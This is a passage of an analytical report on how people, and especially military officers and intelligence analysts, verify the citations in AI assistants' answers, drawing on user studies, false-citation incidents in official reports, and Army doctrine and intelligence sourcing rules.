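| | True answer | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered ratings of false answers, but only people's own searches raised ratings of true ones. People still rated answers with a small error well above the middle of the scale. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a doctrine assistant, because giving a distance as 3 km instead of 5 km is a small error of this kind.

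Unlike ordinary citations, these search results were based on the question alone. Google did not receive the model's answer, so nothing steered it toward pages that agreed with a false one, and about 91% of the results included a correct answer. A system that searches for support after writing its answer looks for pages that agree with that answer, even if it is false. The captain could likewise search the library for "holding area distance" herself instead of opening the paragraph that the assistant picked, though an old manual might still come up first.

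The experiments so far all used mostly good sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park deliberately varied whether the citation supported the answer or led to a working page on something unrelated. Participants answered quiz questions with a chatbot that was right half the time, and some of its answers began with "I'm not sure". After opening the source, participants adopted 57.8% of answers with a matching citation and 16.1% of those with a mismatched one. But across all answers without "I'm not sure", whether or not anyone had opened the source, they adopted 63.3% of those with a matching citation and 60.0% of those with a mismatched one.

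This would fit the idea that a bad citation puts off only the people who look at it, but the study was a pilot with six participants, and its numbers seem inconsistent. Combining the published tables implies that participants adopted about 99% of the unopened answers with mismatched citations but only 62% of those with matching citations, even though they had no obvious way to tell the two apart without opening the link. Sohn and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the result is best treated as an illustration.

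### Physicians who read every citation

Doctors resemble staff officers more closely than quiz players do, because they have professional training, work from official guidelines and answer for their decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians who treat skin conditions answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited passages from a RAG tool called CORA. They had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

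Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the citations, because it had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations or that reconsidered the question without CORA.

The more interesting results concern the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed at first.

| | Physician judged at least one passage supportive | Physician judged none supportive |
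|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven even when the passage lacks the evidence to prove it. The audits also found passages that were relevant but didn't support the answer, and in this experiment trained professionals read such passages and still accepted the answer.

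The comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who clicked and people who didn't. The physicians' judgments of support were not randomly assigned, and the physicians made them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to judge that a passage supported it. There were also only 48 cases in which CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right.

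The study does give a rough idea of how well professionals can check a citation. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 questions, and the researchers took the majority view. The published percentages imply that the physicians found support for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). The earlier example of a captain who reads every cited passage assumed 85% and 15%. With 46% instead of 15%, an answer that passes her check is right about 89% of the time, not 96%. Reading the sources still raises the figure from 81%, but by about half as much as in the example.

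Checking may have been easier in the study than it would be at work, because the tool highlighted relevant sentences and the physicians had to rate every passage before moving on. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that physicians would judge the text and not its publisher. The captain sees the name of an official manual, and this study can't show whether that would make her even readier to find support.

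Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer from CORA. This holds only if the sources are correct and up to date, which isn't guaranteed in a doctrine library.

### Why trust and decisions can move in opposite directions

Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, found that citations raised trust slightly, with little sign that bad citations raised it less than good ones. Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers. These results are compatible, since both effects appear in Kim and colleagues' data. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, but lowered their agreement with the answer.

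Without explanations, sources also raised confidence by 0.95 points when Theta was right but by only 0.51 when it was wrong. Pooling right and wrong answers would have shown only that sources raise confidence.

The content of the sources also mattered. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Perplexity, a search tool, and found that all of them were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Even when asked why a wrong answer was correct, Perplexity returned pages with the right facts, because few websites give the wrong population for Brazil. A participant who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. Opening the random links in Ding and colleagues' study or the broken ones in Li and Aral's could show participants that a citation was bad, but not what the right answer was.

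The effect of a source on agreement with a wrong answer therefore has two parts:

change in agreement = s × R + (1 − s) × A,

where s is the share of people who read the source, R is the effect of reading it, and A is the effect of merely seeing that a source exists. Suppose that a quarter of officers read the source and that the sight of one raises agreement among the others by 4 points. These numbers, like the values of R in the table, are invented.

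| What the source does for a reader | R | Change if 25% read it | Change if 50% read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the wrong answer | −40 | −7 | −18 |
| Has no effect on belief in the answer | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Confirms the wrong answer | +20 | +8 | +12 |

The top row resembles Kim and colleagues' experiment. In the middle row, the citation is irrelevant and readers ignore it. Some would become suspicious instead, which would make R negative, but they still wouldn't know the right distance. In the bottom row, the cited manual has been superseded, and more reading makes the decision worse. Officers who are told to open their sources will therefore catch answers that misstate a current manual, but they may also become more confident in answers that accurately report an outdated one.

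People may also miss a contradiction between a claim and its cited source. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan and colleagues found that citations contradicting the claim beside them had no significant effect on which answer users preferred. If voters had read the cited pages closely, answers with such citations should have received fewer votes. R therefore depends on how carefully people read as well as on what the source contains.

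Seeing contradictions can also lower trust in the tool. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated the language model less favorably when they had search results (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 without), probably because the results exposed some of its errors. If satisfaction drops after the Army adds better source links to a tool, it could be because the links are helping users notice errors.

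### Tools that carry an organization's name

None of these experiments tested an assistant that an employer had issued to its own staff. Blanchard and colleagues call such systems organization-backed advisors, which include customer service chatbots, medical assistants and internal knowledge tools. They found few direct studies of how people doubt, check and rely on false answers from these systems in real settings. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as quizzes and simulated advice.

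The organization's name could raise or lower soldiers' trust. Theta was a prototype that participants had never heard of, while the Army backs VictorBot, so soldiers may assume that somebody has already checked its answers. Their experience with official software may also have made them wary. Blanchard and colleagues note that a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge how much to rely on a tool, but that researchers have hardly studied this.

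They also found no study that varied the subject of the answer to see whether people check some kinds of content more than others. This gap matters for a staff because the captain's questions about holding areas and enemy rockets carry different risks. She may check the intelligence report because an error there is obviously dangerous, but accept the distance because it looks like routine doctrine.

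The evidence suggests that warnings like the one the Marine Corps sent about CamoGPT and NIPRGPT may do little. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three different tasks. A doctrine assistant might display a note under the answer that the tool often cites old editions, with the date of the cited manual beside it.

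## How often people open the cited sources

Apart from any effect of seeing a web address, a source can correct a wrong answer only for someone who opens it. People rarely open sources in ordinary web searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied 900 US adults who let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to Google pages with an AI Overview. Pew Research Center, where the researchers work, had already reported in 2025 that such clicks were very rare.

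People clicked on ordinary search results less often when the page had an overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% for pages without one). They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% against 16%). Google shows overviews mostly for longer queries and questions, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for this and for each person's habits.

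The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews between ten days and six weeks after the searches, so they would have missed clicks on sources that Google had since replaced. Many searches also give people little reason to read the source, such as a search for a shop's closing time. A captain planning a river crossing has good reason to read it.

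People open sources more often in experiments, where researchers usually ask them to judge or use the answers. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people question a chatbot about a disputed public issue, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay. They told participants to use credible and accurate information. One group saw no sources, and the other four saw them in different layouts. The table compares the results with those of the other studies.

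| Study | Task | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Clicking on one of the first three sources in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating answers to one's own questions | Hovering over a citation, which showed its web address | 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%) |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots | Hovering or clicking | At most about 22% hovering and 12% clicking, both with ChatGPT |
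| Kim and colleagues | Answering hard factual questions | Clicking on at least one of three links | 318 of 1,232 cases (25.8%) |
| He and Liu | Writing an essay | Hovers and clicks per person over the whole session | 3.8 to 26.7 hovers and 0.32 to 0.85 clicks, depending on layout |
| Li and Aral | Rating prepared answers | Clicks and time spent on each answer | More of both with references than without |

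None of these measures shows that anyone read a source, and hovering is especially weak evidence. In He and Liu's two layouts that always displayed the source details, there were 24.0 and 26.7 hovers per person, compared with 3.8 and 5.2 in the layouts that hid them. Part of that gap may come from cursors crossing a large box on the way to something else. People can also read a visible box without hovering over it.

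Clicks can understate how often people check sources, because a good preview can make clicking unnecessary. Most of He and Liu's participants never clicked a source. The average was lowest (0.32 clicks per person) when hovering showed the source's title, website and a snippet of its text, and highest (0.85) when people had to expand a list to see those details. Participants sent just under five prompts each, so these averages are roughly one click for every 15 answers and one for every five or six.

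People who click a source don't always doubt the answer. Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Li and Aral, however, found that people who trusted AI answers more also clicked more, though they spent less time on each answer. Some of those clicks probably came from interest in the subject. Many clicks on doctrine in a military tool's records therefore wouldn't be enough to show that officers were testing the answers.

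### A few people do most of the checking

People differed widely in how often they checked citations. Ding and colleagues showed citations to 197 people, and 83 of them (42%) checked at least one. If everyone had been equally likely to check any given answer, about 64% would have checked at least once in ten questions. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one.

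The split was sharper among Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, who each saw four answers with links. Of these, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked every time. If everyone had been equally likely to click, only about 93 would never have clicked, and one or two would have clicked every time. The 45 who always clicked were 15% of participants but accounted for 180 of the 318 cases in which someone clicked a link.

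Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that was right half the time, and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer they were given.

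If officers are like this, a headquarters' average click rate is a poor measure of how well protected it is. A planning section where one habitual checker sees every draft could be safer than a section with twice as many clicks spread over people who check occasionally, but it would lose that protection when the checker went on leave.

People also checked the sources for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study clicked on sources for 154 of 616 wrong answers and 164 of 616 right ones. The wrong answers sounded plausible, so people had little reason to suspect them.

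People also seem to open sources more often when they are being watched. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, the clicking rate was 63.8%. The two studies differed in other ways, including the chatbot and the freedom to ask follow-up questions, so observation may not explain the whole difference. Still, an officer trying out a new assistant in front of its developers will probably check more sources than she does when working alone at night during an exercise.

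### What people say they do

People describe themselves as much more careful. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. 94.7% said they sometimes verified chatbot answers, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

This is compatible with the click rates, because someone who verifies one answer in a hundred and someone who verifies ninety can both say they do so "some of the time". Ding and colleagues' data show the same gap without relying on self-reports, since 42% of people checked something but only 9.8% of answers were checked. People may also exaggerate how often they verify answers because it sounds responsible, but the survey can't show by how much.

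Warren and colleagues also asked about seven ways to verify an answer, including searching the web, comparing several chatbots and asking a friend or an expert. Searching the web was the most common, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. One interviewee said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

Browser records from Yazan and colleagues' experiment support the idea that people do much of their checking without opening the citations. The chatbot had instructions to always provide links, but those links made up only 1% of the pages that participants visited outside AI tools. Participants had a web search button beside the chatbot, and many evidently preferred to look for themselves. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers, but consulting another AI tool did, possibly because the researchers had chosen questions on which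 common search results were misleading.

Some people check answers by questioning the chatbot. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real conversations. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation. This rate excludes answers that got no reply, including those that users accepted, so people probably question a smaller share of all answers.

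Asking the chatbot is also a weak check. If the captain types "Are you sure about the 3 km?", the assistant may search the same store, find the same superseded manual and confirm the figure. Opening the current manual or phoning the engineers would be a better check, but the assistant's click records would include neither. Click rates therefore understate how often people check, and "some of the time" is too vague to correct for this.

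### When it makes sense not to check

Even careful users may check few sources. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, and they call it unrealistic to expect users to verify everything. An assistant would save little time if users had to check every sentence against the manual.

Reading a source is worth the trouble when

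e × d × L > c,

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that reading the source will reveal the error, L is the cost of acting on the error and c is the cost of reading.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and that reading the source takes 2 minutes and reveals 60% of errors. If a wrong room number in an email takes 10 minutes to sort out, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. If wrongly placed holding areas would take 10 hours to replan, checking saves an average of 18 minutes and is well worth doing. The case for checking would be even stronger if the mistake could also get people killed.

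Opening the source is the wrong check when the most likely error is a superseded manual, because d in the formula is then close to zero. The captain should instead use her 2 minutes to find out whether the manual is current.

A staff can estimate how reliable the tool is by checking a random sample of its answers. If officers check n answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, which is roughly 10% for 30 answers and 1% for 300. This assumes that their checks would reveal any error, and the result may no longer hold after the model or the documents change.

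Officers can estimate how often a tool is wrong by checking a random sample of its answers, but they will miss most of the errors. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and officers check a random tenth, they will see about five of the wrong ones. That is acceptable for emails, but for distances, fuel figures and enemy positions, officers need to check each answer before they use it.

Not checking is a mistake when an error would have serious consequences and a quick look could reveal it, or when people trust a tool whose reliability nobody has sampled. Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. Only 38.9% of Warren and colleagues' respondents gave an important or high-stakes subject as a reason for double-checking, although they could choose any number of reasons. The clicks in Kim and colleagues' experiment are weaker evidence, because a wrong answer had very little consequence for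 participants.

### False citations in official reports

Several people normally handle an official document before publication, but false citations have still been published. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, released in May 2025, cited several studies that did not exist. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found seven of them by looking for the papers and contacting the listed authors. One listed author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her.

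The report also misdescribed real studies. One researcher told NOTUS that her study of screens and sleep had tested college students, not children. Other journalists found traces of OpenAI's software in some web addresses, which strongly suggests that someone used ChatGPT to prepare the references. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and issued a corrected version.

Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, and published it in 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, noticed that the report credited a legal scholar he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model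 and repaid part of its fee.

In both cases, someone outside the organizations that had written and approved the document caught the error. The reporters slowly traced the references, while Rudge knew the field well enough to be suspicious at once. An engineer officer might spot a wrong paragraph number the way Rudge did, but only if she sees the draft.

A motivated opponent can also check citations, though no opponent checks those in a brigade's river-crossing plan. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, a US lawsuit in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting cases that an AI system had invented. The airline's lawyers had tried to look up the cases and could not find them.

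These episodes show that checking can fail, but not how often, because they became public only after somebody found the errors. Nobody knows how many false citations reviewers removed before publication, or how many remain unnoticed in official documents. Most of the known errors were invented sources. The sleep study error is closer to what a doctrine assistant is likely to get wrong, because the source was real and a reader had to know what was in it to notice the error.

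No comparable case from a defense ministry or armed force appears to be public. This is little reassurance, because reporters and academics can read a health report but not an operations order or a secret intelligence summary. The people most likely to notice a false citation in one of those would be the staff who had already approved it.

### Records from military tools

There appear to be no published records of how often military users open the sources their assistants cite. A useful record would list which answers displayed citations, which sources users opened, how long each source stayed open and whether it was current. It would still miss checks made outside the tool, such as a phone call to an engineer.

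A randomized trial would reveal more, and *The Washington Post* has shown that an organization can practically run one on its own archive. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes the experiment, which the newspaper ran before it launched an AI search feature. Of 37,561 readers, 26,639 got only ordinary search results, and the other 10,922 also got an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles. Both groups searched the same articles with the same retrieval software. The Army could run a similar trial with VictorBot by giving some soldiers links to whole threads and others links to the exact post, then counting how many in each group opened them.

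## What doctrine and intelligence citations tell a military reader

An officer who opens a cited source still needs to know what kind of document it is. A manual states what the Army has approved, while an intelligence report describes what somebody saw or heard, so the report's reliability depends on who that was and how they knew. An assistant may cite both in the same format, which makes "paragraph 4-17" and "report 231" look like the same kind of evidence.

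### What a manual can settle

The Army publishes doctrine at three main levels. Army doctrine publications set out fundamental principles, field manuals give tactics and procedures, and Army techniques publications describe ways of doing particular tasks. Higher-level publications are more general but no more accurate, so a captain who needs a specific distance will usually find it in a lower-level one.

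Some doctrine is more binding than the rest. Soldiers are supposed to follow procedures as written and use the approved terms and symbols, but commanders have room to adapt principles, tactics and techniques. The Army usually describes doctrine as authoritative but requiring judgment in application.

The captain can't tell from the assistant's sentence, which cites "paragraph 4-17", whether the 3 km minimum is part of a procedure or a technique. She needs a very good reason to depart from a procedure, but if it is a technique, she may choose 2 km or 6 km to suit the terrain.

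A citation to doctrine is strongest when the question is about the Army's own terms and symbols. If a captain asks what "holding area" means or which symbol to draw, the current manual can hardly be wrong, because the Army's approval makes its definitions and symbols correct. Richard Creed, who directs the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, described doctrine as a "foundational language" in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*.

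Paragraph 4-17 may fully support the statement that 3 km is the minimum, but a plan that puts this brigade's trucks 3 km back may still be bad. The only firm ground at that distance may be a wood with a single exit, or the minimum may have been set with mortars in mind, while this enemy has rockets that reach 40 km. An auditor would still score the citation as full support, since the passage establishes the statement.

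Going from "doctrine gives 3 km" to "put them here" takes a judgment about the ground and the enemy that no manual contains. The more an assistant words its answer as advice to a particular brigade, the less of that answer a manual can support. A well-designed tool would cite the manual only for the rule, not for the recommendation.

### Current and outdated editions

A new edition of a manual normally names the publication it supersedes, and the Army keeps an online list of the publications in force. An officer who thinks to check can therefore find out in a minute or two whether a manual is still in force.

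A reader checking whether a cited manual is current can miss its replacement, which may have a different number. The Army's main manual on operations, for example, was FM 100-5 until 2001, when FM 3-0 replaced it. The Army can also issue a numbered change that replaces only some pages of a manual. A copy downloaded before the change then has the right title and edition but an outdated paragraph.

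In a February 2026 release, the U.S. Army describes how an AI tool used an outdated manual to write a question for a doctrine test. This happened even in Creed's directorate, which writes Army doctrine. The person creating the test noticed only because they were an expert on the topic.

The Army doesn't name the tool or the manual, or say whether the question came with a citation. A citation might not have helped much, because the old passage would have matched the question. This user was also unusually well placed to catch the error, knowing the subject and working on doctrine at the time. Soldiers taking the test would have been in a worse position, since anyone who had studied the current manual might have lost a point for a correct answer.

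Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer, told Task & Purpose that the most common hallucination he and his colleagues see is an invented source. His example was a 1994 article in *Military Review* by a Colonel Jones that turns out not to exist. One anecdote can't show how often this happens. Invented sources are also easier to catch than outdated manuals, so writers may notice them more often.

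Creed promises that humans will review every line a model produces for accuracy, and adds that this depends on people who "know their business". Doctrine writers aren't experts in every subject they cover. McMahan says they take their language to experts for a second check, but a brigade headquarters may have no expert to ask.

An outdated manual can also be right. The Army's 1971 manual on combat intelligence, FM 30-5, was superseded long ago, but NATO still uses nearly the same scales for rating intelligence. An assistant that cited FM 30-5 for the meaning of a B rating ("usually reliable") would be correct. If it cited the manual for a rating of 1, it would give the old label, "confirmed by other sources", instead of the "completely credible" used in newer NATO doctrine. The captain can't tell from the old manual which parts are still current, so he or she should check the new edition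 after seeing a warning that a source is superseded, but the warning alone doesn't show that the answer is false.

### What intelligence analysts must tell readers about their sources

US intelligence agencies have formal rules on citing sources. The rules grew out of a law that incorporated findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Belfer Center (2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out the rules in two directives.

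ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever their text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, title, date and classification, a page number if there is one, and an identifier precise enough for a reader to retrieve the source. Either the endnote or the main text should also contain a source descriptor. The descriptor briefly explains what affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception.

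ODNI gives two main reasons for its sourcing requirements: to help readers judge the quality and scope of the sources, and "to enhance the credibility and transparency of intelligence analysis". Official citations are therefore meant to signal credibility, but analysts must also include the details a reader needs to discount that signal, which a bare "report 231" omits.

Some of the finer sourcing rules also fit language-model tools well. Analysts must list background reading separately from the sources that their judgments depend on, and they may not add entries just to show how widely they searched. A RAG tool that lists all five retrieved passages under an answer does roughly what this rule forbids. Analysts must also explain how a source relates to the text if that wouldn't be clear to someone who opens the source.

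Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. They must also express likelihood in fixed terms, in which "probably" means a chance of 55% to 80%. If "probably withdrew" in report 231 had this meaning, there was a 20% to 45% chance that the rocket battery had not withdrawn. The assistant dropped "probably" and stated that the battery had gone.

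The author may not have used that scale, because the directives don't cover everything a staff reads. Directive 206 applies to finished analysis that agencies designate and circulate outside their own organization. It doesn't automatically cover a raw report or a chatbot's answer. In a crisis or a fast unit-level operation, ODNI also lets agencies release a product before its sourcing is complete and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. The captain may get such a product on the day it comes out, when she needs it, but before the remaining citations have been added.

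Good sourcing doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes three separate tests: whether the product meets analytic standards, whether it is accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. He considers none of them perfect.

In December 2024, ODNI issued a further standard on citing public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it also covers AI-generated reporting. Pangea Research explains that analysts must describe the AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed, because a different model version or prompt can produce a different result. When a data provider passes on another party's material, the citation must also identify the original owner and any changes made to the material.

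That standard is for open sources, so it may not apply to report 231, but the captain faces the same problem. If she copies the assistant's sentence into her briefing and cites the report, her commander will assume that the sentence matches the report. He won't know that a model wrote the sentence and left out the word "probably".

The directives also show that a date can reveal little about whether a document is current. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists Directive 203 under January 2, 2015, with no amendments, although it notes amendments to other directives. ODNI's own copy begins with two later amendments. These concern annual training and an official who hears analysts' complaints, so the 2015 text is probably still safe to use for the sourcing rules, but a reader would have to find the amendments to know that.

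### Separate ratings for the source and the information

Reports from the field often carry a rating such as B2 or C3. The British Admiralty's naval intelligence division devised the system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. The letter rates the source, mainly on its past performance. The number rates how likely the information is to be true, given everything else known. The rules require the two ratings to be made independently, because a good source may pass on a rumor and a known liar may tell the truth.

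In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains to estimate the probability that a report was true when it carried only a reliability rating or only an accuracy rating. The table shows the wording of the scales at the time and the captains' average answers.

| Source | Average chance of truth | Information | Average chance of truth |
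|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | not asked | 6: truth cannot be judged | not asked |

The grades F and 6 mean that the rater had no basis for a judgment, as with a source who has never reported before. They are easy to misread as the worst grades.

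Now suppose that the captain reads report 231 in full. All of its contents are invented.

| In the report | What it would tell the captain |
|---|---|
| Rated C3 | The source is fairly reliable and the information possibly true |
| A truck driver heard from his cousin that the battery had left | The driver didn't see it go |
| It left on the night of the 9th, and today is the 14th | It has had five days to come back |
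| "Probably withdrew, single source, unconfirmed" | It may never have left |

She sees none of this if the assistant gives only the report's number, and she may not find all of it by following the source link. Ratings and dates are often in a header, and software that splits reports into passages may separate the header from the text below it. The link could then open on the driver's story without the C3 rating. A builder could avoid this by storing the rating as a label, like a page number, and printing it in the citation, as in "Report 231 (C3)", which adds only a few characters.

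### How officers and analysts use the ratings

Readers would still interpret a printed rating differently. In Samet's study, captains about to finish a course for military intelligence officers put the chance that a "possibly true" report was true anywhere from 40% to 80%. They agreed much more on the order of the ratings than on the probability each one implied.

The captains also paid more attention to the information than to the source. Samet showed them 100 pairs of reports, with the two reports in each pair predicting attacks on different camps. One report had the better source rating and the other the better information rating. The captains chose the report with the better information rating 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report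 from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38% chance.

Only 10 of the 37 treated the ratings as independent, as the manual told them to. The other 27 expected an A source to come with a 1, a B source with a 2 and so on, which was a fair description of what raters did. Samet cites an earlier Army field exercise in which fewer than half the reports had ratings. Of those that did, 87% had matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were rated B2.

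In 2019, Irwin and Mandel suggested that B2 is popular because it presents the information as valuable without making the rater seem overconfident. A grade that most rated reports receive can't do much to separate good reports from bad ones, and a citation that a tool attaches to every answer has the same weakness.

The captains relied most on the rating of the information, which may also be harder to assign than the rating of the source. In a follow-up to the field exercise, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer about half the time when they rated information, and much less often when they rated sources. These were different officers from Samet's, and an instructor's answer isn't necessarily correct, but the result still gives reason to doubt that printing "C3" next to a citation would fix the problem.

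In the most useful recent study, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw combinations of the two ratings without any reports. They used 100-point sliders to judge how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those ratings would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

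The analysts rated E1 information as more accurate than A5 information (d = 0.27), but A5 as more trustworthy. Both questions were about the information, so the word "trustworthy" seems to have made them think of the source. They were about equally likely to use either. For the four combinations that Kelly and colleagues examined, analysts were more willing to use information they thought was more accurate. Trustworthiness ratings had no significant association with use after controlling for accuracy ratings.

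In the civilian experiments, citations raised trust ratings slightly. If officers answer as these analysts did, a famous manual title could lead them to rate an answer as more trustworthy without making them more likely to put the figure in a plan. But the analysts judged bare codes and had no decision to make, and more than a third said they weren't familiar with the scales.

Members of the public answered similarly. They too rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1, although they saw no significant difference in accuracy. This gives some reason to expect results from civilians to carry over to trained readers, at least in direction. The analysts reacted more strongly, however. Source ratings accounted for about half of the variation in their answers and about a quarter of the variation in the public's, and the figures for information ratings were nearly the same. This suggests that trained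 readers make more use of details about a source when they have them.

Mandel, Irwin and others had found that analysts give less consistent answers when the two ratings conflict. Kelly and colleagues also tested this finding, using a different measure of error, and their analysts were least consistent when the ratings agreed. The scoring method may have produced the earlier result, so it would be premature to design a citation display around it.

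### One source counted several times

Suppose the assistant cites four reports on the battery's withdrawal, and the captain finds them much more convincing than one. Report 231 contains the truck driver's story. Report 236 is the brigade's daily summary, which repeats report 231. Report 240 comes from an allied unit that spoke to the same driver. In report 244, division headquarters draws on the other three and states that "multiple reports" indicate a withdrawal. The driver's cousin is the original source for all four. This is circular reporting, in which copies of one claim come back looking like independent confirmation.

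Some arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the captain starts out thinking that the battery is as likely to have left as to have stayed, and that a report like the driver's is 1.5 times as likely if it left as if it stayed. With n independent reports,

odds that it left = 1.5ⁿ.

One report gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Four independent reports give about 5 to 1, or 84%. Four versions of the cousin's story count as only one report, so the captain should stay at 60%.

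Circular reporting can also corrupt the ratings. An officer who finds report 240 in the files may take it as confirmation and upgrade the driver's story from C3 to C1. Samet's captains gave a C3 report a 60% chance of being true and a C1 report 87%. Samet raised a related problem when he asked what a rating of "confirmed" is worth if several sources report the same highly improbable thing.

Retrieval software may make this problem worse. Reports that copy one another use nearly the same words, so a similarity search tends to return them together. Four versions of the driver's story could leave no room in the results for a drone report that shows the rockets still in the wood.

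Under ODNI's rules for addressing this problem, analysts should cite the most original source that gives the information in usable form, which here is report 231 rather than the division's summary of it. ODNI also strongly encourages them to add a statement on the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. A program could group near-identical passages, but it would probably miss report 240 because the allied unit described the same driver in its own words. Someone would have to ask who the source was to find the overlap, and an agency that protects its sources may not answer.

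The story of the outdated manual is a harmless example of one source appearing to be two. After the Army published its release, DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* repeated the incident and named the release as its source. An assistant that searched the news could cite both pages, and a reader might count two confirmations of an event that only the Army has described. Task & Purpose interviewed McMahan separately, but its article doesn't mention the incident, though it supports the general point that doctrine writers run into AI errors.

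Doctrine can circulate in the same way. If three engineer companies copied the 3 km figure from the old manual into their own standing instructions, a search might return all three alongside the manual, and the captain would see four citations for a rule the Army has dropped.

### Would trained readers be harder to persuade?

No published experiment appears to have varied the citations in AI answers shown to soldiers, staff officers or intelligence analysts. Studies of source ratings come closest, but their participants did not read language-model answers or open cited documents.

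Military readers may well demand more than the civilians did. Analysts in the US agencies get annual training in standards that include describing the quality of a source, so a citation with no date, rating or descriptor may strike them as unfinished. The analysts in Kelly and colleagues' study responded to ratings more strongly than the public did. McMahan said "I'm paid to check it" when asked about the errors that AI makes in doctrine work.

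But the same training could make officers defer more. They learn from manuals, and their superiors expect plans to follow doctrine. In a headquarters, a familiar title may end a discussion that an unfamiliar web address would not. Professional training didn't protect the physicians who read CORA's cited passages. Deferring to a manual is usually sensible, but it fails when the manual is out of date or doesn't fit the ground, and the captain gets no warning when that happens.

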